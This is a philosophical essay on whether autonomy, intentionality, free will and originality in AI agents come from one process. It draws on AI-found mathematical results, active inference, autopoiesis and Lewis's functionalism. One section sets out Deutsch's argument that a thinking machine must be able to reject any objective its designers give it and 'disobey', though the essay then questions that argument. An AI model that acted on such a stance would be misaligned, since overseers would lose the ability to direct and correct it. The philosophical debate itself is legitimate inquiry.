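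Timothy Gowers suggests a way of putting a number on the difficulty. Suppose k bits is the length of the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct the proof, and t is the time they would then need. The difficulty is something like

2^k + t,

because experts with no hints could still try all 2^k possible sets. "Look for a counterexample" might cost a single bit, since the main alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers would count it as more, because hardly anyone thought the conjecture was false. He guesses that the hints for this proof are fairly short in total, and shorter than those for Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem. His measure has an advantage over the Lovelace test, since it rates the idea and not people's ignorance of the machine. It still depends on which experts one has in mind.

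Wood also points out that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work. If a human author did this, readers would assume the author had arrived at the ideas independently, but they cannot assume this of a model that is in some sense familiar with all the literature. The disproof itself was new, but it is hard to say which of its ingredients were new to the model.

The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, concerns maps made of polynomials. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, one can undo the map in the neighbourhood of any point. The conjecture was that one can then undo it everywhere. On July 19, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found using Claude Fable 5. With u standing for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to

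(u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output does not determine the input. At the first point, u is 1 and the only nonzero term is u³z = −1/4. At the second, u is −1/2, the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the terms in the other two coordinates cancel.

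Anyone can check this in a few minutes, but finding it is much harder. Terence Tao notes on his blog (What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026) that the determinant of a map like this could be a polynomial of degree 18. All 1,329 non-constant coefficients of such a polynomial have to vanish. He considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. There is also some evidence that the model had not memorised the answer. Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude about the conjecture two days after the announcement, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. One reply is weak evidence, since models sometimes fail to recall what they have read, but it is consistent with mathematicians' surprise.

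Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, rather than the model or Alpöge, prompted the question. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's announcement credits Mathew with this and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and others had done so in Lean, a similar program.

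At first nobody could explain why the map worked. Mathew told Roytburg (2026), for *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that one could check it but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". The mathematician David Speyer gave a geometric explanation on July 23, four days after the map appeared. His explanation doesn't show how the model found the map, but if a result were original because nobody could explain it, the map would have looked less original once he had explained why it worked.

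In December Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator turns vectors into other vectors, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has none. According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), the construction links increasingly large finite-dimensional spaces. It uses operators that reduce every vector to zero if applied often enough, and adds small disturbances so that the sequence approaches an operator with the desired property. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's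 researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

| Result | Who set the question | Who found the argument | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | Erdős posed it and OpenAI included it in a test | An internal OpenAI model | OpenAI staff, then outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian, July | Keller posed it and Mathew suggested it to Alpöge | Claude Fable 5, with Alpöge | Mathematicians, Lean and Isabelle |
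| Invariant subspace, December | Mathematicians posed it decades ago; who chose it for Claude is unclear | An internal Anthropic model | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic knew the method beforehand in these cases, so Jefferson's complaint about prearranged methods does not apply. Neither does Lovelace's denial that a machine could anticipate mathematical truths. Jefferson's other complaint, that machines answer only the problems people give them, still holds for at least the first two cases.

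### Which step earns the credit

Mathematicians disagree about who should be named as the author of such work. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which reserves authorship for people.

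Hardly anyone denies that a model found the unit distance proof, so much of the dispute is about which step counts. *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Under that rule, the author is whoever answers for the result if it is wrong. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected to naming only the people who prompted the model and checked its proof, because he saw the result as an achievement of the whole company. Turing's teacher would have disagreed with the weight this view gives to the people who built the system.

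In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Guo (2026) would credit people only for what standard AI tools could not have done, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or taking responsibility. He would give no credit for the rest, even if a person did it by hand. This may be a sensible way to judge a job application, but it is a poor definition of originality, because better tools would reduce the credit for an author's next paper even if the author worked exactly as before.

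Later papers mostly credit Alpöge with the Jacobian result. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, says that Alpöge refuted the conjecture and that Claude assisted with the proofs and writing in Gao's own paper. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that the great conjectures are named after the people who posed them rather than those who settled them. He thinks this is because asking the right question takes a brilliant mathematician.

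Other mathematicians care most about the earlier work that a result depends on. The Leiden Declaration states that models often fail to cite the human work they synthesise, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that twenty-five leading mathematicians raised questions of attribution and plagiarism in an open letter in September.

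Checking a proof has also become a separate step from understanding it. Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the proof. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that the proof had passed the computer check but that he did not understand it yet. A machine check also covers only the formal version of a proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

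*Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, calls the Declaration's stance on human authorship a political statement, not a consequence of the concept of an author. That seems right. Mathematicians may have good reasons to keep authorship for people who can answer for their work, but that rule does not settle whether a model originated the argument. By Boden's historical standard, the models did originate new arguments.

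### Whether creativity needs autonomy or intention

Researchers in computational creativity, who build programs that paint, compose or write, have asked whether more than a new and valuable product is needed. Jennings (2010), in *Developing Creativity*, worried that such programs merely carry out their programmers' taste. He proposed that a system has creative autonomy if it meets three criteria:

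- autonomous evaluation: it can judge its own work without asking anyone else;
- autonomous change: it starts and guides changes to its own standards, without anyone telling it when and how;
- non-randomness: neither its judgments nor the changes to its standards are purely random.

A painting program that scores pictures by a formula its programmer wrote may meet the criterion for autonomous evaluation, but it does not meet the one for autonomous change. A program that changes how it scores pictures after exchanging work with many critics could meet all three criteria. Jennings thought that creative autonomy would come from this kind of social contact.

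Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, examine intention by repeatedly asking why a system made what it made. For most programs, the answers soon lead to the designer's purposes, so the program has no reasons of its own. They look for a minimal agent for which the answers would end in its own purposes, and they model it on living things, which act to keep themselves going. They suggest that one way to build such an agent is to have it maximise its empowerment, meaning its influence over what it will sense next.

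The Jacobian counterexample is a hard case for both proposals if they are meant as conditions on originality. Fable's reason for looking for the map traces directly back to Alpöge, and then to Mathew. The model also didn't have to change any standards, because mathematicians had long ago settled what counts as a counterexample. Yet the map was new, surprising and valuable. Likewise, a doctoral student who solves a problem her supervisor gave her has done original work, and mathematicians do not think less of a proof because it follows the accepted rules.

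Jennings's criteria suit art better than mathematics, since a painter has no outside standard as firm as proof. Even in mathematics, though, some evaluation has to happen before there is a proof. The OpenAI model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to refute a conjecture that experts believed. Shankar noticed that it moved quickly through many ideas until it reached the crucial one and then worked on that methodically, so it apparently judged for itself which idea was worth pursuing. Originality may well require that much autonomy, but the model was choosing subgoals, as the bug-fixing agent also does, rather than setting its own final goals.

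Buzzard said in July 2026 that people had tried to get machines to ask mathematical questions, and that the results were "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". A machine that keeps asking such questions is more independent of its users than Fable was when it worked on Mathew's suggestion, but it is less original. This is one mathematician's judgment of the machines of that summer, and Gowers guesses that AI will soon ask interesting questions too. If it does, the same systems may be able to both ask interesting questions and find original answers, but the Jacobian result will still be an original answer to a question the machine did not choose.

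## Theories that derive the capacities from one process

The Jacobian result separates originality from choosing one's own questions, but the two could still have a common source. Showing that they do requires naming the process and deriving the capacities from it. Active inference starts from a quantity that an agent keeps low, the theory of self-maintaining systems starts from the living cell, and Deutsch starts from the making of explanations. None of these theories is meant to derive all five capacities, so a defender of the one-process claim has to supply some of the steps.

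### Active inference

Karl Friston and others developed active inference in theoretical neurobiology to explain how living things perceive, learn and act. It treats all three as ways of reducing free energy, which roughly measures how badly an agent's model of the world fits what the agent senses. The agent can reduce free energy by correcting the model, or by acting so that it senses what the model predicts.

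An agent that plans has no future observations to work with, so it has to estimate. It gives each possible plan a score, the expected free energy, and favours plans with low scores. In the short form that *Mind Dreamer* (2026) gives, the score is

G(π) = − I(s ; o | π) − E[log p(o)].

Here π is the plan, o is what the agent will observe, and s is the state of the world, which the agent cannot observe directly. The first term is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects to learn about s from o. The second is the preference term, in which p(o) is high for observations the agent wants and E averages over the observations it expects under the plan. Both terms carry a minus sign, so a good plan is one that lets the agent learn something or get something it wants.

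In active inference, a preference is a probability. An agent that wants cheese has a model in which seeing cheese is likely, and it acts to make the model come true. The information term behaves differently from an ordinary reward because, as *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) points out, it depends on what the agent believes at the time. Once an agent has read a signpost, for example, it gains nothing from reading it again.

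Wilson, Friston and colleagues derive intentionality from this formula. The agent's probabilities for hidden states are its beliefs, and its preferences over observations are its desires. Both enter the score that determines the action. Beliefs and desires therefore cause the action together, which the philosopher Donald Davidson required for an action to be intentional.

They derive autonomy from the same source, because they think it always amounts to independence of action, which depends on the agent's own intentions, beliefs and desires. When a car moves up the industry's scale of driving automation, for example, the intentional decision passes from the driver to the car. They therefore treat "autonomy" and "intentionality" as more or less interchangeable when describing an action.

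Another remark of theirs counts against this. They say an action performed on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to that person's mental states. But such an action can be entirely intentional. A clerk who files a report for her manager files it on purpose, and if the bug-fixing agent has intentions at all, it has them while carrying out the programmer's request.

A defender of the one-process claim can take the derivation further than Wilson and colleagues do. The plans the agent scores are its alternatives, and scoring them gives it control over which one it carries out, so it has functional free will. The information term also leads the agent to seek information it lacks, which might be where original work begins.

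### The T-maze

Wilson and colleagues demonstrate their account in a simulated T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other a shock, with equal chances of either arrangement. The agent can go left, right, or down to a cue, an arrow pointing toward the cheese. If it enters an arm, it cannot leave and keeps getting whatever it found there. It has two moves but plans only one ahead, so it cannot value the cue for leading to the cheese and has to value the information for its own sake.

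Suppose that, measured in bits from a common baseline, the preference is +2 for cheese, −2 for a shock and 0 for either arrow. The scores are then:

| Situation | Action | Information gain | Average preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left or right | 0 | ½ × 2 − ½ × 2 = 0 | 0 |
| Start | Cue | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| After an arrow pointing left | Left | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| After an arrow pointing left | Right | 0 | −2 | 2 |
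| After an arrow pointing left | Cue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent reads the arrow and then goes to the cheese, so one rule produces both its curiosity and its pursuit of the goal.

Wilson and colleagues measure agency by empowerment, the most information that the agent's actions can carry into its next observation. At the start, left and right both give an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent cannot tell their results apart. It therefore has in effect two actions, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In a trap, every action has the same result, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. After the cue, the three actions lead to three different observations that the agent can predict, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The agent increased its empowerment by minimising expected free energy, though nobody told it to increase empowerment. Wilson and colleagues conclude that empowerment does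 not need to be added as a separate objective.

The result depends a good deal on how the maze is set up. In the model, going left gains no information, even though an agent that gets a shock there has learned where the cheese is. This is because the model treats what happens in the arms as a coin toss that reveals no hidden state. If the hidden state were simply the side with the cheese, going left would also gain one bit of information, all the actions at the start would tie at −1, and the agent would have no reason to read the arrow first.

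Empowerment also depends on such choices. In a version of the maze from the software package pymdp, the agent also observes its own position, and there are 24 possible combinations of observations. Each action leads to a different set of these combinations, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues report this, and it is one reason they designed a smaller maze. They suggest counting only the observations the agent has preferences about.

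### Separate parts in one formula

An experimenter can change one part of the formula without changing the others. If the experimenter swaps the preferences for cheese and shock, the agent still reads the arrow but then walks to the shock, with the same beliefs and the same way of planning. If the agent believes that the arrow points at random, it no longer has a reason to visit the cue, but its preference for cheese stays the same.

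Wilson and colleagues rely on this separability. They borrow computational phenotyping from psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's behaviour and look for the settings that explain it. They attribute an agent's strange behaviour to wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model of the world, because the agent always minimises expected free energy. This diagnosis makes sense only if the agent's beliefs, preferences and model of the world can vary independently.

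The planning rule can also vary. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) ran agents through a T-maze 200 times, with and without the information-seeking part of the rule. With it, the agent visited the cue to the reward's location every time and always found the reward. Without it, the agent never visited the cue and found the reward 48% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Removing that part stopped the agent from seeking the information it needed but left its preferences and ability to move unchanged.

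In a second task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares around it. An agent with the information-seeking terms succeeded in 89% of runs, as did one that instead had a correction for the fact that a planner cannot control chance events. An agent with neither succeeded in 4%. The correction could therefore replace curiosity in this task, though not in the first. Nuijten and colleagues explain that the key and the door come into view as the agent walks around, so it has no separate cue to seek out.

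Nuijten and colleagues also aimed for unification, and they prove that planning by expected free energy follows from minimising ordinary free energy, which also governs perception and learning in the theory. But for the proof they have to add special terms, called epistemic priors, to the agent's model. An agent without those terms minimises free energy just as well but is not curious. "Minimising" is therefore as unspecific as Burgess's "selection". The explanation for what an agent does lies mostly in what it minimises, which has several parts.

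Friston has also treated intention as something extra. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, distinguish three kinds of behaviour:

- reactive behaviour responds to a stimulus without anticipating its consequences, as a thermostat does;
- sentient behaviour follows from predicting what the agent will sense if it acts, and insects may be capable of it;
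- intentional behaviour aims at a particular end state, perhaps many steps away, and mammals may be capable of it.

"Sentient" is a technical term here and does not mean that the agent feels anything. A sentient agent chooses actions with probabilities that depend on −G. An intentional agent uses −G − H instead, where H penalises any move that would cut the agent off from its intended end state. The agent finds these moves by working backwards from that state. This account resembles the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an intention is a commitment to a plan, not just a strong desire.

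Friston and colleagues tested the effect of H in a simulation of an earlier experiment, in which nerve cells in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. The simulated player without H learned the game but failed at a harder version, and adding H restored its performance. Friston and colleagues' definition of intention requires H, so an agent can minimise expected free energy without having intentions. Wilson and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires only preferences over observations. A defender of the one-process claim can adopt the broader definition, but must then accept that the player without H acted intentionally, even though it failed at the harder game.

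### Wanting the cheese and having a choice

The empowerment values in the T-maze all measure potential empowerment, which is what the agent could bring about if it were free to choose its actions with any probabilities. Wilson and colleagues contrast this with actual empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. They illustrate the difference with an example they credit to their co-author Daniel Polani, who helped invent the measure. A footballer with the ball can usually send it in many directions. In front of an open goal she still could, but because she wants to score, there is only one thing she will do.

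An agent that loves cheese will always read the arrow and then take the cheese. Wilson and colleagues therefore say its actual empowerment is always 0 bits, even when its potential empowerment is 1.585 bits. The more firmly the agent's preference determines its actions, the less those actions could have varied, so if actual empowerment measures options, an agent with a strong enough preference has none.

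A defender can reasonably answer that only potential empowerment matters for free will, much as List said that Luther could have recanted but was not prepared to. But potential empowerment depends on the maze and the agent's beliefs about it, not on what the agent wants, which is set separately. An agent that loved shocks, or one that wanted nothing, would also have 1.585 bits after reading the arrow.

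The formula explains originality even less well. Nuijten and colleagues use a longer version with a term called novelty, which covers only the information the agent expects to gain about fixed features of its world, such as which arm holds the reward. An agent that seeks novelty in this sense finds out which possibility in its model is true, and in these experiments the researchers had specified the possibilities beforehand. Deutsch objects more generally that Bayesian updating, the kind of inference that active inference relies on, can adjust existing guesses or choose among them but cannot produce a new one. If he is right, an active inference agent would need another process to invent hypotheses.

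It is also unclear whether the theory describes language-model agents. Wilson and colleagues could read their agent's beliefs and preferences directly because they had written them into it. Nobody wrote separate beliefs and preferences into the bug-fixing agent's network, and only experiments could show whether the network computes anything like an expected free energy. Wilson and colleagues hope that their method will work on AI systems of any design, but their worked example uses one small maze.

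### Self-maintenance

In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things differ from everything else in that they produce themselves, a process they called autopoiesis. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react, so neither can continue without the other. Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that outside events can disturb such a system, but its own organisation determines how it responds.

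Varela later generalised the idea to non-biological systems and called the general property autonomy. This is a third meaning of the word, in addition to those used by engineers and moral philosophers. A system has this kind of autonomy, which might be called organisational autonomy, if it is a network of processes that keep one another going.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, built a theory of agency on this idea. They complained that most definitions of an agent take words such as "goal" and "action" for granted, and they looked for an organisation that would generate what those words describe. In their view an agent has to meet three conditions:

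- individuality: it marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the boundary;
- interactional asymmetry: it is the active source of its dealings with its surroundings;
- normativity: it regulates those dealings by norms of its own, which it can fail to meet.

An agent can be the source of an action without supplying all the energy for it. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements of its wings. The same physics governs a dive off a cliff and an accidental fall, but the diver caused the change from standing to falling. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define interactional asymmetry as an agent's ability to alter, at certain times, the conditions under which it interacts with the world.

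They derive all three conditions from a single organisation, and their main example is a bacterium:

1. The reactions inside it depend on one another, and each would run down on its own. Together they form a network that is distinct from everything around it, which makes the bacterium an individual.
2. The network survives only under certain conditions. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer happens to think. This gives it norms.
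3. Food runs out and conditions change, so sooner or later the bacterium has to adjust its dealings with its surroundings, for example by swimming toward more sugar. This makes it the source of what it does.

This derivation explains where an agent's preferences come from, which active inference takes as given. In the T-maze, the researchers decided that the agent would like cheese, whereas the bacterium's need for sugar follows from what the bacterium is. The bacterium is also harmed if it fails to find food, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

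Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

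The cell, the person, the kitten and the bacterium all produce and maintain themselves, but only the bacterium is acting. The person's tremor comes from her but serves none of her norms. The warmth that serves the kitten's norms comes from its mother. Self-maintenance may make all three conditions possible, but it does not guarantee that a given behaviour meets all of them.

Self-production is also not quite enough to make a system an agent in general. Tomczyk reports Ezequiel Di Paolo's argument that a system could in theory produce itself and yet have no way to compensate when its conditions get worse. An agent also needs to be adaptive, and the definition in *Defining Agency*, which Di Paolo co-wrote, lists this as a separate requirement.

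Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, further separates agency from autonomy. Tornadoes and flames arguably sustain themselves as individuals, but few people would call them agents. He also objects that the conditions for agency depend on where an observer draws the system's boundary. If the system is the whole cat family rather than the kitten, the movement that warms the kitten starts inside the system and may count as an action. Cummins admits that a cat family may be a poor example of a self-sustaining system. He also calls the definition circular, because saying a system "engages in" altering its interactions already suggests that someone is doing something. Barandiaran and colleagues concede part of this, because a modeller often has some freedom to decide what counts as such an alteration.

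Even if the theory explains agency, it explains little about free will and originality. A bacterium is a complete agent by this definition, but in theorists' simplified picture, it only switches between swimming straight and changing direction at random, with odds that depend on whether the sugar is increasing. According to Tomczyk, Howard Pattee thinks that a system can replace the energy it loses only if it can select between alternatives, which would connect self-maintenance to having options. But the bacterium's selection is closer to that of Burgess's gearbox than to the weighing of options in List's account. Barandiaran and colleagues call their definition minimal and leave intentional agency to later work.

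### Whether language models could maintain themselves

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the three conditions to language models such as ChatGPT and concluded that the models are not autonomous agents.

A language model fails the individuality condition because people build it and keep it running, and nothing it does produces or repairs it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the trained network, the hardware underneath or something else. The model fails the normativity condition because its developers chose the error measure that training reduced, and because performing badly does not put it in danger of falling apart. Barandiaran and Almendros think it fails the interactional asymmetry condition only in part, because a model on its own only reacts to a prompt, but memory, tools and a loop let it change the situation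 it reacts to next.

One of their supporting points, that a model does not realise it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, is out of date. The bug-fixing agent reads a failing test and revises its repair without anyone asking. But the point about danger still holds, because if the agent never fixes the bug, the programmer has a problem and the agent carries on as before.

Barandiaran and Almendros call a system automatic if it works without human intervention but does not define its own identity or norms. On this theory, a system can have a high degree of engineering autonomy and no organisational autonomy.

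An artificial system might still have the right organisation. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since the processes that sustain one another could be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. Barandiaran and Almendros use one of themselves as an example. He thinks of himself as a philosopher, so he struggles to write his lines correctly, and doing so maintains the habits that make him a philosopher. His norms come from an identity he maintains by acting, and they go well beyond staying alive.

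Tomczyk expects that an artificial agent, if anyone ever makes one, will function like a living organism without being biologically alive. Its designers could not specify it completely, because it would need room to produce and maintain itself. She also argues that a person together with a smartphone can meet the conditions, as can some groups of people. But the living members supply the norms in those cases, so the cases do not show that a machine could meet the conditions alone. A language-model agent that had to earn money for its servers, and stopped running when the money ran out, would have something at stake, but it would still depend on a network that a company had trained.

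A self-maintaining machine would be remarkable, but it would do little to support the one-process claim. Language-model agents already work unsupervised for long periods, plan their own steps and find new mathematics without maintaining themselves, so self-maintenance cannot be what produces those capacities in them. A defender can reply that these are only imitations of autonomy and originality. But that reply means that today's artificial agents lack the capacities, which is a different claim from saying that the words name one process inside them.

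### Explanatory creativity

Deutsch derives the capacities from thinking, by which he means creating explanatory knowledge. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that thinkers guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses. Early humans needed this ability even to imitate one another. Someone who watched a neighbour cut a groove in wood and fill it with dry kindling had to guess the purpose of each action before she could copy the whole procedure.

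From this account of thinking he argues that a thinking machine must be able to disobey. The argument has four main steps:

1. Creating explanations is a search among ideas, and no criterion fixed in advance tells the searcher which ideas are true.
2. Objectives are ideas too. Thinkers create them, criticise them and improve them during the same search.
3. A designer who fixes a machine's objective therefore puts some ideas out of its reach, including the idea that the objective is a bad one.
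4. So a machine that can really think must be able to reject any objective its designers give it.

According to Deutsch, programmers have improved chess engines by narrowing the search more and more to moves likely to win. A thinking machine could also learn to win, but it might decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. Elementary textbooks describe a computer as a "Totally Obedient Moron", and Deutsch wants the opposite, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

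Of the three theories, Deutsch's comes closest to the full claim that autonomy, intentionality and free will name one process. A machine that thinks in his sense produces new ideas, and its explanations are about something. It chooses its own methods, criteria and objectives, so it governs itself and is independent of its designers' goals. It also chooses what to do, and Deutsch does not require indeterminism for this. He says that a thinking machine that used a source of true randomness would still think if that source were replaced with a deterministic substitute.

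Deutsch argues for only part of this. His essay gives an argument for the need for open objectives, but it only lists free will among several things that make building a thinking machine unlike other programming tasks. When the website Edge asked its contributors for their "last question", he replied with a single sentence, asking whether the relation of creativity to free will poses the same question as the relations of qualia (the felt qualities of experience) to computation, risk to probability, and morality to epistemology. He gave no argument there and did not say that creativity and free will are the same thing.

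Deutsch's claim that all thinkers create knowledge in fundamentally the same way lies somewhere in between. He says it follows from Popper's argument, which his essay only sketches. "Conjecture and criticism" may also describe several mechanisms, just as "selection" does. Deutsch points out that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory, but two thinkers that can compute the same things might still compute them differently.

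The third step of the argument is also open to doubt. A chemist whose employer tells her to improve a battery may discover much about why batteries fail. She could question the assignment, but it doesn't follow that her discovery depended on that ability. The unit distance proof raises the same difficulty for machines. Either the proof is explanatory knowledge, which a system created while working toward an objective it had not chosen, or originality in mathematics does not depend on Deutsch's process.

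Deutsch could answer that the model might have been able to reject the problem but did not. His history of human creativity allows for unused abilities. He thinks that people could already think creatively hundreds of thousands of years ago, but that their cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. They used their creativity to copy traditions faithfully. If this is right, the process was present while people showed almost no originality or independence, and it took a different kind of society to bring these out.

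An experiment might settle whether a model has such an unused ability, but Deutsch doubts that anyone can test for disobedience. He compares such a test to a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject and gives extra credit to pupils who miss the exam. A machine that disobeys because its examiners want it to is obeying them, while disobedience that nobody wants may only be a malfunction. He expects people to recognise a thinking machine when they see one. Until they do, researchers cannot switch off the supposed process in an artificial agent to find out which of its capacities disappear.

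## Functionalist accounts and whether one state fills several roles

Friston, Barandiaran and Deutsch each start with a process and ask which capacities follow from it, whereas functionalists start with the role that a word such as "intention" describes and look inside a system for whatever fills it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that a state counts as a thought or a desire because of the role it plays in a system, regardless of what it is made of. A functionalist can therefore ask whether one state in any artificial agent fills all the roles that the five words describe.

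### Lewis's method

The philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a general procedure in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), where he explained it with a detective story.

A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room and explains how X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. He never says who they are, but his listeners understand the names, because each stands for whoever did what the story says. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of nobody else, they have to conclude that X is Plum. The procedure has four steps:

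1. Write the theory as one long sentence containing the new terms.
2. Replace each new term with a variable.
3. Put "there are x, y and z such that" in front. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and it contains only words that people already understood.
4. Find the things that make the sentence true. Each term names the thing in its place.

Lewis thought that words for mental states work as if someone had introduced them in this way. The theory consists of platitudes that everyone knows, such as what tends to cause pain and what pain makes people do. If scientists find a brain state that fits, an identity follows:

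pain = whatever fills role R (from the meaning of the word)

brain state N = whatever fills role R (from physiology)

so pain = brain state N.

A few of the platitudes can be false. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when the right time was 11:37, his story is strictly true of nobody, but his listeners can still conclude that Y is Peacock.

### A toy theory with four terms

Suppose someone explains the bug-fixing agent in four sentences:

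- An intention forms in response to a request and keeps later steps aimed at one outcome.
- Choice takes several candidate actions and passes on the one that best serves the intention.
- Self-direction starts the next step when nobody has prompted the agent, until it has fulfilled the intention.
- Novelty, meaning whatever produces new ideas, supplies choice with candidates that nobody gave the agent.

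Lewis's method turns them into a single sentence. There are w, x, y and z such that

- w forms in response to a request and keeps later steps aimed at one outcome;
- x takes several candidate actions and passes on the one that best serves w;
- y starts the next step when nobody has prompted the agent, until it has fulfilled w;
- z supplies x with candidates that nobody gave the agent.

Four letters do not have to stand for four things. If a detective says only that X forged the will and Y poisoned the soup, the butler may have done both. The toy sentence could therefore fit an agent in several ways:

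- One realizer fills all four roles. A single mechanism in the network holds the aim, compares the candidates, starts each step and produces new ideas.
- Each role has its own realizer. A text file holds the request, a short program ranks the candidates, a timer starts each step and a random generator proposes edits.
- Some roles share a realizer. The network proposes and ranks the candidates, while the file and the timer do the rest.
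- Nothing comes close to fitting. Perhaps the agent's steps seem to have an aim only because the same test keeps failing.

In the last case, "intention" names nothing in the agent. Lewis thought that the other terms would then name nothing either, because they all get their meaning from one theory and "stand or fall together". Even if the terms do fail together, that doesn't support the claim that they name one process. If the detective invented his story, X, Y and Z all name nobody, but the story is still about three people.

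Lewis also required that only one set of things fit the theory. If a second trio fits the detective's story, X names nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. This condition is a problem for artificial agents because if a small part of the network does the choosing, the whole network arguably does too, and so does the network together with its computer. If we may pick the largest candidate, the one-process claim is true of every agent, since the whole agent does everything the agent does. The claim is interesting only if it is about the smallest part that does each job.

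Even perfect behavioural tests would not settle whether the four terms name one process, because agents with different mechanisms can behave alike. Suppose one agent has a single mechanism for all four roles, another has the file, the ranking program, the timer and the generator, and both make the same edits in the same order. The four terms would name one thing in the first agent and four in the second. Lewis noted that different states might fill the same role in different organisms.

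Lewis's other example is a machine whose states engineers at first know only through rules, such as "in this state, this input leads to that output". Once they have a complete account of the machine's insides, they can say which currents and voltages those states are. The account must be complete to rule out a second set of states that follows the same rules, and nobody has such an account of a large language model.

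### The role and what fills it

Functionalists disagree about whether a mental term names a role or the state that fills it, much as "the Prime Minister" can mean an office or the person who holds it. Suppose that activity in certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres, fills the role of pain in people. Realizer functionalists identify human pain with that activity, while role functionalists identify pain with the more general property of being in a state that fills the role.

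For a role functionalist, intention and choice are different if their roles differ, even if one part of the network fills both. Being Prime Minister, for example, differs from being party leader even when one person is both. If the roles do differ, the one-process claim fails, and no one needs to examine a machine to show this. A defender of the claim therefore needs the realizer version of functionalism, on which the answer depends on what researchers find in each system.

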